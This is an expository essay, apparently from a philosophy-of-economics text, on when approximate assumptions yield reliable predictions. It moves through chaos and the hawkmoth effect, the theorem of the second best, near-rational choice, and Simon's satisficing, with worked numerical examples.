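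Duhem wrote that "it will do no good to increase the precision" of the measurements. The path that keeps circling the horn "will not be able to get rid of these unfaithful companions", the paths that start close to it but eventually leave. Greater precision only means that those paths circle the horn more times before leaving. Duhem concluded that for the physicist, the question of whether the path stays near "remains and will always remain unanswered".

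That conclusion is a little too strong. On the surfaces that Hadamard studied, a particle that has gone far enough up a horn never comes back, and a slight change in its direction won't stop it from getting there. A precise enough measurement can therefore show that a particle will escape, if it is going to, but no measurement can show that it will stay.

Fletcher points out that Hadamard's problem, oddly, meets Hadamard's own later requirement that solutions depend continuously on the data. This is because continuity can depend on how long the prediction has to hold. Suppose two objects fall side by side in a vacuum, and one starts a millimetre per second faster. They are 3.6 metres apart after an hour and would be about 32 kilometres apart after a year, if they could fall for that long. We could keep them within a metre of each other until any given deadline by making their starting speeds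 similar enough, but only equal speeds would keep them that close forever. Hadamard's particle is likewise predictable up to any fixed time, and continuity fails only for predictions about all time.

Duhem suspected that whether the planets will always stay near the sun might be equally unanswerable. He did not conclude that Newton's mechanics was a bad theory of the planets, as Fletcher argues against another reading of Duhem. With the same small errors in its data, the same theory can satisfy continuity when it predicts next year's eclipses and fail it when it predicts whether the planets will stay near the sun forever.

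Scientists can sometimes restore continuity by narrowing what they count as possible. Fletcher's example is geophysicists who infer the density of the earth's interior from earthquake waves. Tiny changes in the measurements can lead to enormously different densities, so they exclude or penalize solutions in which the density varies wildly over short distances. Similar measurements then give similar answers. This adds an assumption, and if the density really does vary that way somewhere, the method will tend to miss it.

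### Errors that double

Even where continuity holds, it may not help in practice. The standard example is the logistic map, which biologists have used as a simple model of animal populations. If this year's population is a fraction x of the largest possible one, next year's is 4x(1 − x). The table shows two populations that start one millionth apart.

| Year | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.300001 |
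|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The substitution x = sin²θ shows why, because it gives 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle θ, and so doubles any error in it. Errors in x grow faster in some years and shrink in others, but on average they double too. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, slightly more than a million, so an error of one in a million becomes an error of order one.

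Continuity still holds here for any fixed number of years. The graph of 4x(1 − x) is nowhere steeper than 4, so n steps multiply an error by at most 4ⁿ. For the populations in the table, this guarantees only that the error after 20 years is at most about a million, which is useless because the populations always lie between 0 and 1.

Measuring the starting population to one more decimal place extends the forecast by only about three years. To forecast the population a century ahead, a biologist would need to know the present population to about one part in 10³⁰. A bound on the prediction error is useful only if it is small at the accuracy people can achieve.

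Averages are much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, the population averages 0.5 over the long run and spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1. Exceptions include a population of exactly 0.75, which never changes, but a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of being an exception. A biologist who wants only the long-run average doesn't need to measure the present population.

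### Error in the law itself

The only error in the table was in the starting point, but an idealization is often an error in the rule itself. An economist who assumes that managers maximize profit may be wrong about how managers make decisions, and better data on this year's prices will not correct that.

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith examined this kind of error in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). They imagined a forecaster who believes that the fish population in a pond follows the logistic map, when it follows a slightly different rule. If the logistic map gives g for next year's population, the true rule in their example gives 0.98g + 0.02g². The two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single year.

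Suppose the forecaster knows that the population starts at exactly 0.3. After eight years the model gives 0.448 and the true figure is 0.345. After ten years the model gives 0.043 and the true figure is 0.347.

A cautious forecaster would give probabilities instead of a single number, and Frigg and his co-authors mainly wanted to test such forecasts. They argued that detailed probability forecasts from non-linear models can fail when the model's rule is slightly wrong, including climate projections for small regions decades ahead. Suppose the forecaster knows the starting population only to within one part in a million, and runs the model from many points in that range. After ten years all her runs lie within about a thousandth of 0.043. She will therefore be almost certain of a wrong result, because her probabilities allow for error in the starting point but not in the rule. In the paper,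 a bookmaker who offers odds based on the model's probabilities tends to go bankrupt. Philosophers call this problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in the starting point grows large.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the fish in the pond show much less than this. Part of the disagreement is about structural stability. In Fletcher's summary, a system is structurally stable if all systems with sufficiently similar rules behave in qualitatively similar ways. If a system lacks this property, some systems with very similar rules behave in qualitatively different ways, but that doesn't mean that most do, that the difference appears soon, or that it matters for the question someone is asking. In 2019, Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas found no good grounds for thinking that small errors in a model's rule generally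 ruin its forecasts in this way.

The pond example supports the critics on long-run averages. The population averages about 0.4975 under the true rule and 0.5 in the model, so the model's average is off by only half the largest one-year error. The model's probabilities are misleading only for a limited period. In the first few years, the two rules give nearly the same population. After about 30 years, the small uncertainty about the starting point has spread across the whole range under either rule, and the two sets of probabilities nearly agree.

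But a different small error can make the average badly wrong too. Changing the 4 in the logistic map to 3.990267 alters the next year's population, calculated from the same starting value, by less than 0.0025, which is half the error in the pond. From almost any starting point, the population now eventually settles into a cycle of five values, roughly 0.500, 0.998, 0.010, 0.038 and 0.147. Its long-run average is 0.34 instead of 0.5.

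Mathematicians have shown that numbers as close to 4 as one likes can lead to repeating cycles. Some of these cycles have even lower averages, so strictly speaking the long-run average is not continuous at 4. They have also shown that such numbers take up a shrinking share of the range as one approaches 4, and that a typical number very near 4 gives irregular behaviour much like the original rule's.

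The dispute over the hawkmoth effect is largely about whether to judge a small error in the law by what it can do or by what it usually does. Winsberg and his co-authors have the stronger argument if Frigg's group meant that small errors usually do serious damage, since an example can't establish that. But saying what usually happens requires a way of counting possible laws. That is easy when only one number can vary, and much harder when the whole form of the law is in doubt, as it is for a theory of how managers decide.

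### When a truer assumption predicts worse

Correcting a false assumption can make a prediction less accurate, even when the prediction depends continuously on the assumptions and doesn't amplify their errors. Suppose a baker forecasts how many loaves she will sell on Saturday. She wrongly assumes that no rival shop has opened nearby, which makes her forecast 10 loaves too high, and that there is no street fair, which makes it 9 loaves too low. Together, these errors make her forecast one loaf too high. If she learns about the rival and corrects for it, but still doesn't know about the fair, her forecast will be 9 loaves too low.

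Her assumptions are now closer to the truth on any reasonable measure, since one has become true and the other hasn't changed. Her error bound has also improved. Errors of 10 and 9 loaves could have put her out by as much as 19, and now she can be out by at most 9. But a bound limits only the worst case, which can improve while the actual error gets worse.

Correcting an error at random would still reduce the total error on average. If the baker's errors of 10 and 9 loaves are as likely to add up as to partly cancel, correcting the larger one reduces her total error from 19 loaves to 9 half the time and raises it from 1 to 9 the other half, so her average error falls from 10 loaves to 9.

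Economists, however, keep the theories that have predicted well, and a theory with false assumptions can predict well because its errors cancel. Correcting just one of those errors is therefore more likely to worsen the predictions than it would be in a theory picked at random. This is a good reason to follow Friedman and check whether a more realistic assumption improves the predictions before adopting it. But the errors may not keep cancelling. If the rival is still there next Saturday and the fair has gone, the uncorrected forecast will be 10 loaves too high, which only someone who had looked at the assumptions would have foreseen.

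### The theorem of the second best

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a result that people often cite against approximation in general. Economists had worked out the conditions under which an economy uses its resources efficiently, such as that every price equals marginal cost. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is, in general, no longer the best policy.

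*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey 2007) summarizes an example from the original article. A small country produces one good and imports two others at fixed prices. The government can't remove the tariff on one import and must choose a tariff for the other. Free trade would be best if both tariffs could be removed, which might suggest setting the second tariff at zero.

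Suppose the country bakes its own bread and imports tea, which carries the fixed tariff. Its people will buy too much bread and too little tea. If the other import is butter, which they eat with bread, the best tariff on butter is higher than the one on tea, because expensive butter discourages them from buying bread. If the other import is sugar for the tea, the best policy is to subsidize it. If the other import is a substitute for both bread and tea, the best tariff on it lies between zero and the tariff on tea.

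Let x and z be the departures of two policies from their ideal settings, and let welfare be −x² − z² − xz, which is highest when both are zero. Suppose z is stuck at 1. Keeping x at zero then gives a welfare of −1, while moving it to −½ gives −0.75. This happens because the term xz makes the effect of each policy depend on the other. Without that term, the best x would be zero whatever z was.

Economists call a function without such interactions separable. Lipsey accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to separable parts of an economy, but he knows of few if any demonstrated cases. Hammerton and Patra also correct a common exaggeration of the theorem. It establishes only that we can't assume the second-best policy matches the ideal in the respects that are still achievable, not that the policy must differ from the ideal in every respect.

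As it stands, the theorem concerns which policy is best, not how accurate predictions are. It would hold even if the government could foresee the effects of every tariff perfectly. But Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that the mathematics applies in many other fields. For example, Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, argues that people who try to get closer to an ideal of rational belief can face the same problem.

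The theorem's logic can also be applied to accuracy instead of welfare. If two false assumptions put a prediction out by e₁ and e₂, the squared error is (e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂, and the last term is an interaction like xz. With the baker's e₂ fixed at −9, the forecast is most accurate when e₁ is +9, not zero. This counts against the idea that predictions improve steadily as assumptions get closer to the truth, for the same reason as the baker's forecast.

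Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem does not count against continuity, because its proof requires welfare to be a smooth function of the policies, so small departures from the ideal have small effects. In the example, a government that ignores the theorem and keeps x at zero loses z²/4 compared with the best it could do. That is 0.25 when z is 1, but only 0.0025 when z is 0.1. A government whose other policies were all nearly ideal could therefore ignore the theorem with little loss of welfare. Lipsey doubts that any government is in that position. His list of departures from the ideal in real economies includes monopolies, missing markets, poor information and the costs of entering an industry, and he thinks most of them will persist.

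## Nearly maximizing utility and making nearly the same choices

The government that kept its second tariff at zero lost very little by its mistake. People make such mistakes too, and these are a problem for Simon's principle, because someone can come very close to maximizing expected utility while doing something quite different from what a maximizer would do.

### Shortfall and margin

An agent's shortfall is the expected utility of the best available option minus that of the option the agent chooses. The margin of an alternative is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the alternative.

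Suppose a baker cares only about profit and can put her stall in one of three places, with expected profits of $100, $98 and $40 a day. The second place has a margin of $2 and the third a margin of $60. If she always uses the second place, her shortfall is $2 a day. If she uses the best place nine days in ten and the worst place on the tenth, her shortfall averages $6 a day. So a baker who never picks the best place can be closer to maximizing profit, measured by shortfall, than one who picks it 90 percent of the time.

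Economists call an agent near-rational if its utility falls only slightly short of the maximum, however far its choices are from the optimal ones. This measure of closeness is right for predicting the baker's income but poor for predicting where her stall will be.

### Why small losses permit large errors

Suppose now that the baker's daily profit in dollars is 100 − (x − 10)², where x is the number of trays she bakes. She does best with 10 trays, which earn her $100. With 9 or 11 trays she earns $99, so she can be within 1 percent of the maximum profit even when x is off by 10 percent. An error of 1 percent in x costs her only one cent.

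Something similar happens near the top of any smooth curve. Let U(x) be the utility of choosing x, and let x* be the best choice. Close to x*,

U(x) ≈ U(x*) + U′(x*)(x − x*) + ½U″(x*)(x − x*)²

The slope U′(x*) is zero, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving slightly uphill. The loss from choosing x instead of x* is therefore about ½|U″(x*)|(x − x*)², which grows with the square of the error. An agent with a shortfall of s can thus miss the best choice by about √(2s/|U″(x*)|). This error bound shrinks to zero as the shortfall does, but slowly. Making the baker's choice ten times as accurate would require making her shortfall a hundred times smaller.

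The square law fails when the best choice lies at an edge. If the baker's oven holds only 8 trays, she should bake 8, although profit is still rising at that point. Baking one tray fewer then costs her $5, compared with $1 if she had room for 10 trays and baked 9. Thresholds are a more extreme case. The saver who contributed one cent too little had a large shortfall because she lost the government's whole $1,000. An economist who knows that savers have small shortfalls can therefore be confident that they reached the threshold.

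By the envelope theorem, when circumstances change slightly, the best attainable result changes, to a first approximation, by as much as it would have if the agent had carried on as before. The baker's formula, 100 − (x − 10)², equals 20x − x², which is her profit in dollars if a tray sells for $20 and baking x trays costs x² dollars. If the price rises to $22, her best choice is 11 trays, for a profit of $121. If she doesn't notice and keeps baking 10, her profit still rises from $100 to $120, so she gets $20 of the possible $21 gain.

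This makes it hard to predict how she will respond to the price. The table shows what she might do if she tolerates losing up to $1 a day.

| Price per tray | Best number of trays | Trays she might bake | Change in output, exact maximizer | Change in output, this baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | 9 to 11 | | |
| $22 | 11 | 10 to 12 | +10% | −9% to +33% |
| $40 | 20 | 19 to 21 | +100% | +73% to +133% |

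After a 10 percent rise in the price, she might bake anywhere from slightly less to a third more. The theory predicts better when the price doubles, because ignoring the change would then cost her $100 a day.

### Near-ties and Berge's theorem

The baker at least bakes roughly the right number of trays. But suppose a school-leaver would get 10 units of utility from a career as a nurse and 9.99 from one as a ship's engineer. If she becomes an engineer, she gets within 0.1 percent of her maximum utility, but almost everything she does for the next forty years will be different from what she would have done as a nurse.

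Exact maximizers are hard to predict here too. An economist who overestimates the value of the engineer's career by 0.02 will predict the wrong career even if the school-leaver maximizes utility exactly.

In 1959, the French mathematician Claude Berge proved a general theorem about how the best choice depends on circumstances. It has three conditions:

- Utility depends continuously on the option and the circumstances together.
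- The set of available options is never empty and is always compact. For options that we can describe with a finite list of numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
- The set of available options itself changes continuously with the circumstances, so that options don't suddenly appear or vanish.

Under these conditions the best attainable utility varies continuously, but the best choice can jump. Suppose a career in nursing is worth 10 and the value of a career in engineering rises gradually from 9.99 to 10.01. The best attainable utility rises from 10 to 10.01 without a jump, but the best career switches from nursing to engineering when the value of engineering passes 10.

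The theorem does restrict these jumps. If circumstances approach some limit and the best choices approach some option, that option must be among the best at the limit. The school-leaver's best career can switch when the value is exactly 10 because both careers are then best. If there is only ever one best option, the best choice can't jump. The baker only ever has one best amount, because she can choose any amount in a continuous range and an amount between two equally good ones is always better than either.

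Berge's theorem is about exact maximizers, but similar reasoning applies to near-rational agents. If utility is continuous and the set of options is compact, every option with a small enough shortfall is close to some best option. Suppose this were false. Then there would be a sequence of options whose shortfalls shrank to zero but which all stayed at least some fixed distance from every best option. Because the set is compact, a subsequence would converge to some option in it. By continuity that option would have no shortfall, so the subsequence would be converging to a best option, which contradicts the fixed distance.

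So if there is a single best option, Simon's principle holds for choices as well as utility, in the sense of continuity. But this gives no error bound, because continuity doesn't determine how small the shortfall has to be. For the school-leaver, it has to be less than 0.01.

The result also needs the set of options to be compact. Suppose an agent can choose any number x from zero upwards and gets a utility of 1 − x/(1 + x²). The only best choice is zero, which gives a utility of 1, but choosing 1,000 gives about 0.999 and choosing a million gives about 0.999999. However small the shortfall in utility, the agent's choice can still be arbitrarily far from the best one.

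### What a small shortfall guarantees

We can still get a useful error bound if we know the margins. Suppose an agent's expected shortfall is at most s, and every wrong option costs it at least m. If it chooses wrongly with probability P, its wrong choices alone contribute at least P × m to the shortfall. So Pm ≤ s, and therefore

P ≤ s/m

If s is 1 and m is 100, the agent chooses wrongly at most 1 percent of the time. If m is 2, the bound rises to 50 percent, and if m is 1 or less, the bound guarantees nothing. We can't improve on the bound without knowing more about the agent, because an agent that makes a mistake that lowers utility by exactly m with probability s/m has a shortfall of exactly s.

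An economist can make a prediction more reliable by making it less precise, because "wrong" can mean whatever would make that particular prediction false. The baker with the $2 shortfall may never use the best place for her stall, but she can use the worst one, which earns $60 less than the best, on at most one day in 30. If a baker's expected shortfall is $1 and her profit is 100 − (x − 10)² when she bakes x trays, we can't be confident that she will bake exactly 10. But baking fewer than 8 or more than 12 would cost her more than $4, so she does it on fewer than a quarter of days. She bakes fewer than 5 or more than 15 on fewer than 4 percent of days.

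An average shortfall over many decisions gives less assurance about any one of them. Someone who loses an average of $1 over 100 decisions might make 99 perfect choices and lose $100 on the other. The average implies that at most one decision cost her $100 or more, but that is little help in predicting what she chose in that decision.

To apply the bound, we also need to know what the agent wants. An economist who doesn't know that the school-leaver hates the sight of blood may calculate a large margin in favour of nursing when there is none.

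### Spending and saving

Economists have sometimes tested whether people make the choice a theory predicts when another choice would be almost as good. According to the permanent-income theory, people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, so they save most of a temporary windfall. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated how much a consumer would lose by instead spending exactly her income every quarter. In the settings that economists had used for popular tests of the theory on national data, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter.

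Several such tests had rejected the theory. Cochrane concluded in the working-paper version that small transaction and information costs could account for the rejections. A consumer may reasonably not bother to work out her long-run income if doing so takes even a few minutes each quarter. She would then be almost exactly as well off as the theory predicts, but her spending would follow a different pattern.

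Cochrane proposed treating the range of behaviour that would leave people only trivially worse off as "economic standard errors" for a theory's predictions. Unlike a statistical standard error, which allows for chance, an economic one allows for the possibility that people have little reason to do exactly what the theory predicts. This partly provides the measure of tolerance that Simon found missing from statistics, although it depends on what matters to the consumer, not to the person using the theory.

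The losses are small partly because national income changes smoothly. Losses grow with the square of the fluctuations, so a household whose income fluctuated ten times as much would lose roughly a hundred times as much by spending all of it. Cochrane's figures are therefore a stronger objection to tests on national data than to the theory's predictions about a household that wins a lottery.

Andre, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Quick-Fixing*, looked for this difference in individual households. They give the example of someone who lives for two periods, wants to consume equal amounts in both, and gets 5 percent more income than usual in the first. If she spends the whole windfall at once, she consumes about 2.5 percent too much in the first period but loses the equivalent of only 0.03 percent of her lifetime consumption. For a 50 percent windfall, the same formula gives a loss of about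 2 percent, nearly 70 times as large.

In late 2023 they asked about 5,000 American households how they would change their spending and saving over the next three months after various one-time gains and losses, from $50 to $10,000. For the $50 gain and loss, 68 percent of the households followed one of four simple rules:

- leave spending unchanged;
- leave saving unchanged;
- spend gains, but cover losses out of savings;
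- save gains, but cover losses by spending less.

When the amounts became large enough, these households abruptly abandoned their rules and from then on behaved much alike. In the September 2025 version of the paper, following the rules cost each household an estimated $17 per quarter on average.

The standard theory predicted better when more was at stake. A household's finances and demographic characteristics, which are supposed to determine how much of a windfall it spends, explained only 13 percent of the variation in responses overall, but more for larger gains and losses. We would expect this if predictions with large margins are more reliable.

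The households only said what they would do, but Andre and colleagues cite other research in which such answers matched actual spending well. The $17 figure is less direct evidence because it is based on a model in which households would maximize utility perfectly if they didn't follow these rules. If households want something the model leaves out, their real losses could be larger or smaller.

### Tax changes and working hours

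An elasticity is roughly the percentage by which a quantity changes when a price changes by 1 percent. Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, worked out how wrong an estimated elasticity can be if people only nearly maximize utility. Suppose buyers tolerate an average loss equal to a fraction δ of what they spend on a good, and the elasticity would be ε if they all maximized utility exactly. Average demand can then be above or below the optimal level by a proportion of about √(2εδ). If ε is 1 and δ is 1 percent, this is √0.02, or about 14 percent.

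When a study compares demand before and after a price change, both amounts can differ from what would maximize utility, as with the baker's output. Suppose δ is 1 percent and the study finds an elasticity of 0.2. If the price changed by 20 percent, the true elasticity could be above 2 under Chetty's formula. If it changed by 40 percent, the true elasticity could be at most about 0.85. One large price change can therefore be more informative than several small ones.

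Chetty found that near-rationality matters much less for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a refrigerator. With the same tolerance and an elasticity of 1, total demand can be off by only about 1 percent. Like the school-leaver, a person who is almost indifferent can choose either way and lose almost nothing. But if tastes vary smoothly across the population, few people will be that close to indifferent, and everyone else would lose appreciably by choosing wrongly. Near-ties can therefore make individual choices unpredictable while total demand remains fairly predictable.

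Chetty's main application was the effect of taxes on how much people work. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates substantially. Assuming an elasticity of 0.5, Chetty calculated that someone earning $100,000 before the reform would have done best by earning $13,000 more. But ignoring the reform would have cost that person only $1,000 a year, after allowing for the unpleasantness of the extra work. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500, nearly 3 percent of net earnings.

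Studies of the reform found short-run responses only among top earners, who had the most to lose by ignoring it. This fits the idea that people respond when not responding would leave them much worse off. But Chetty thought top earners' large responses most likely came from changes in how they reported their income, not in how much they worked, so the pattern is weaker evidence for this idea than it appears.

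Studies of other tax changes produced widely varying elasticities. Chetty took 15 estimates based on working hours or taxable income, excluding studies that looked only at top earners, and calculated the range of true elasticities consistent with each if δ was 1 percent. Many of the ranges were wide, but all included the values between 0.28 and 0.54. A tolerance of only 0.5 percent of net earnings was enough to reconcile all 15 estimates, with an implied elasticity of 0.33. Even with a tolerance of 5 percent, the range was 0.15 to 1.23.

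The theory can therefore still be useful when people are only nearly rational, as long as economists have enough evidence and report a range. Chetty came close to providing what Simon's argument required by calculating how far the conclusion could be wrong for a given departure from the assumption. But he had to assume the size of the departure, and regarded 1 percent as a plausible benchmark. He also assumed that the elasticity was the same in every study. His ranges are valid only if the theory is correct apart from people's failure to maximize exactly, so they don't hold if an economist is wrong about what people want.

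### Measuring closeness from choices

Economists can try to measure how close people are to maximizing utility instead of assuming it. The most common measure is an efficiency index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972.

Suppose a shopper buys four apples and two pears on Monday, when apples cost $2 and pears cost $1. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and four pears. She spends $10 each day, but on either day she could have bought the other day's fruit for $8. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices. Afriat's index is the fraction to which her budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction, which is 0.8 here. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

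The index is related to shortfall, because a person who scores 0.8 behaves like someone who maximizes some utility function but wastes up to 20 percent of her money. But the index uses whichever utility function makes her waste smallest, and she may be wasting much more by her actual preferences.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, analysed three earlier experiments with about 3,700 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Each person chose 25 times how to divide points between two accounts. The price of points in each account varied from choice to choice. Only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. In one American sample of 1,119 people, the median score on Afriat's index was 0.889.

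Even a perfect score doesn't show that someone maximizes expected utility. A participant who always puts three points in account A for every one in account B scores 1, because her choices never conflict. But suppose a point costs two tokens in A and one in B. She might pay 70 tokens for 30 points in A and 10 in B, when 10 in A and 30 in B would cost 50. Either choice gives her an equal chance of 30 points or 10, so nobody who maximizes expected utility and wants more points would pay the extra 20 tokens. Echenique and colleagues found that a substantial number of participants with perfect scores had put more points in the more expensive account at least once.

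Matthew Polisson and his co-authors had adapted Afriat's index to expected utility by shrinking the budgets until the choices fit that theory. The median score on this version was 0.730 in the same American sample. Across all three experiments, only five people's choices exactly fitted expected-utility maximization with an aversion to risk.

Echenique and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on how far we would have to distort the odds to make a person's choices fit. A score of zero means a perfect fit, and a score of e means that the odds must be off by a factor of 1 + e in at least one choice. The median in the American sample was 2.533, so a typical participant acted at least once as if one of the accounts had about a 78 percent chance of paying, although the accounts were equally likely to pay. Echenique and colleagues showed that distorting the prices or the utilities instead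 of the odds gives the same score.

This measure depends on a person's worst choice, which may have been a slip. But leaving out each participant's one or two worst choices didn't change the general pattern of results. Echenique and colleagues also tested statistically whether participants might be expected-utility maximizers who misperceived the prices. Even under the assumptions that produced the most rejections, they could reject that hypothesis for only 30 percent of people in the Dutch sample and for 11 and 21 percent in the two American ones. These percentages depended heavily on how much misperception they allowed, and failing to reject the theory doesn't show that it is nearly true.

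Anyone who maximizes expected utility and dislikes risk will shift points away from an account as it becomes relatively more expensive. People closer to expected utility on Echenique and colleagues' measure tended to do this, but people with higher scores on Afriat's index did not consistently do it more than people with lower scores.

One participant scored 1 on both Afriat's index and the expected-utility version, but was far from expected utility on the new measure. This person divided the points almost equally every time, often putting slightly more into the more expensive account. Like the baker who ignores a change in price, someone can have a very small shortfall and still respond to prices in a way the theory rules out.

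The new measure has an advantage in this comparison because it largely measures whether people respond to prices in the right direction. All these results come from the same 25 choices that produced the scores. To find out whether people with high scores are easier to predict, researchers could calculate each person's score from some of the choices and use the theory to predict the others.

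## Bounded rationality as an approximation to maximization

Simon did not believe that people come close to maximizing expected utility. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he called human rationality at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the kind that game theory assumes. If he was right, his own principle does not justify economists in treating people as maximizers, and they would have to build their theories on true statements about how people decide.

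Simon gave some of his evidence in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). By his summary of the experiments, most people choose as expected-utility theory predicts when a gamble is simple and transparent enough, but the smallest complication makes many or most of them depart from it. In one experiment, people earned rewards for correctly guessing the next symbol in a random sequence of 70 percent Xs and 30 percent Os. Always guessing X would be right 70 percent of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and guessed X about as often as it appeared, which gives a success rate of only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent.

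In other experiments, some people ignored what they already knew in favour of new evidence, while others gave new evidence too little weight. An economist therefore can't repair expected-utility theory with a correction in one direction. By 1978, Simon had concluded that the theory was "not even a good approximation" of what people do.

But "crude" can describe either how people choose or how well they do, and a crude method can still produce results close to the maximum. For satisficing, the method Simon had most in mind, we can calculate how far the results fall short.

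### How satisficing works

Simon's main example was someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He suggested that the seller might treat every price as either satisfactory, with a payoff of 1, or unsatisfactory, with a payoff of 0. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because she may have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives. He added that if extra money matters much less to her above a certain price, the two-valued payoff may approximate her preferences well.

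She then proceeds as follows:

1. She sets an aspiration level, which is the lowest price she will accept.
2. She considers the offers in the order in which they arrive.
3. She accepts the first offer that reaches her level, and stops looking.
4. If she has trouble finding a satisfactory offer, she lowers the level. If satisfactory offers come easily, she raises it the next time she sells something.

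Simon admitted that the last step was a vague principle. He also noted that a more persistent person might respond to failure by looking for new alternatives instead of lowering her standard.

Satisficing can save an enormous amount of calculation. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ different sequences. In two positions he tried, a player looking for a good move instead of the best one had to examine fewer than 100. But satisficing also makes the player harder to predict. A player who finds a way to force checkmate will generally take it without looking for another. To predict her move, we therefore need to know the order in which she considers her options, and Simon had no theory of that order.

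### What a poor standard costs

Suppose that each offer for a house is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars, and that waiting for an offer costs the seller 2. She can wait for as many offers as she likes but can't go back to one she has rejected. If she accepts the first offer of at least r, she will need 100/(100 − r) offers on average and will sell for an average of (100 + r)/2. Her expected gain after paying for the wait is therefore

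V(r) = (100 + r)/2 − 200/(100 − r)

At the best standard r, accepting an offer of exactly r is worth as much to her as going on, so the expected improvement from one more offer must equal the cost of getting it. The next offer will exceed r with probability (100 − r)/100, and by (100 − r)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (100 − r)²/200. This equals the cost of 2 when r is 80.

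| Standard | Average number of offers | Average selling price | Expected gain after waiting costs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 | 9 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 | 5 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 | 81 |

The shortfall is (r − 80)²/(2(100 − r)). Near 80 it grows roughly with the square of the error, like the baker's loss from baking the wrong number of trays. But the denominator shrinks as r approaches 100, so setting the standard too high is worse than setting it too low by the same amount. The seller loses 5 if her standard is 20 too low, but she never sells if it is 20 too high.

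A seller who satisfices with a standard of 70 gets 98 percent of what a maximizer would get, without calculating anything. An economist can treat her as a maximizer to predict sellers' gains, but not to predict how long houses stay on the market. Sellers with standards of 60 and 90 fall short of the maximizer's gain by the same amount, but the seller with the standard of 90 waits for four times as many offers.

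Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, modeled a searcher who has a limited number of periods, collects a reward in each, and can keep any reward that satisfies her. They proved that the best standard is always finite and above the average reward. If rewards follow a bell curve and she has 100 periods, it is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. In this model too, a standard that was too high reduced her rewards more than one that was too low by the same amount, which is a reason for caution when she isn't sure what is available. But Landgren and colleagues note that uncertainty can justify a higher standard if she learns about the rewards by searching. Searchers did much worse when they judged what was available by looking only at peers who were doing better than they were.

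A seller who starts too high can recover by lowering her standard. If she starts at 95 and drops by 5 after every rejection, her expected gain is about 76, compared with 57.5 if she stays at 95. She doesn't need to know any probabilities to do this. Adjustment matters even more if she has misjudged the market. If nobody would ever offer more than 50, a fixed standard of 80 would keep her waiting forever.

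*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model of a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. The learner scores each action by taking its value minus a satisfaction level and multiplying the result by the share of past trials in which it chose that action. If an action's value is above the level, choosing it more often raises its score, so the learner settles on it. If every action's value is below the level, choosing one more often lowers its score, so the learner keeps switching.

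Simon thought that choosing with an adjustable standard, or aspiration level, might in the long run be equivalent to choosing optimally once search costs are counted. That depends on how people adjust the standard. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (2026) gives a formula from an earlier model, for which experimental support was inconclusive. The new standard is b times the old one plus (1 − b) times the latest price, with b between 0 and 1. If our seller applied this formula to one house after another, her standard would average 50 in the long run, because that is the average offer. A standard of 50 would be best if waiting for each offer cost 12.5, but the formula gives the same average whatever the cost.

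### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon (1976) introduced two terms for the distinction these examples illustrate. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving the person's goals under the given conditions. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. For our seller, a standard of 80 is substantively rational. If she doesn't know how likely the various offers are, starting with a high standard and lowering it may be procedurally rational.

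Simon illustrated the distinction with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods determine the substantively rational diet, no matter who is eating. Someone studying procedural rationality would ask how a person could find that diet and how much calculation it would take.

The distinction matters most when a best answer exists but is too hard to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. Simon thought that for large problems of this kind, a theory of rationality has to be about efficient ways of finding good routes, since neither people nor computers can check them all.

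On the substantive view, an economist can predict what people will do from their goals and circumstances alone. On the procedural view, she also needs to know what information they have, how they represent the problem and how they calculate. This is why Simon thought economics needed psychology, and why many economists did not want to follow him.

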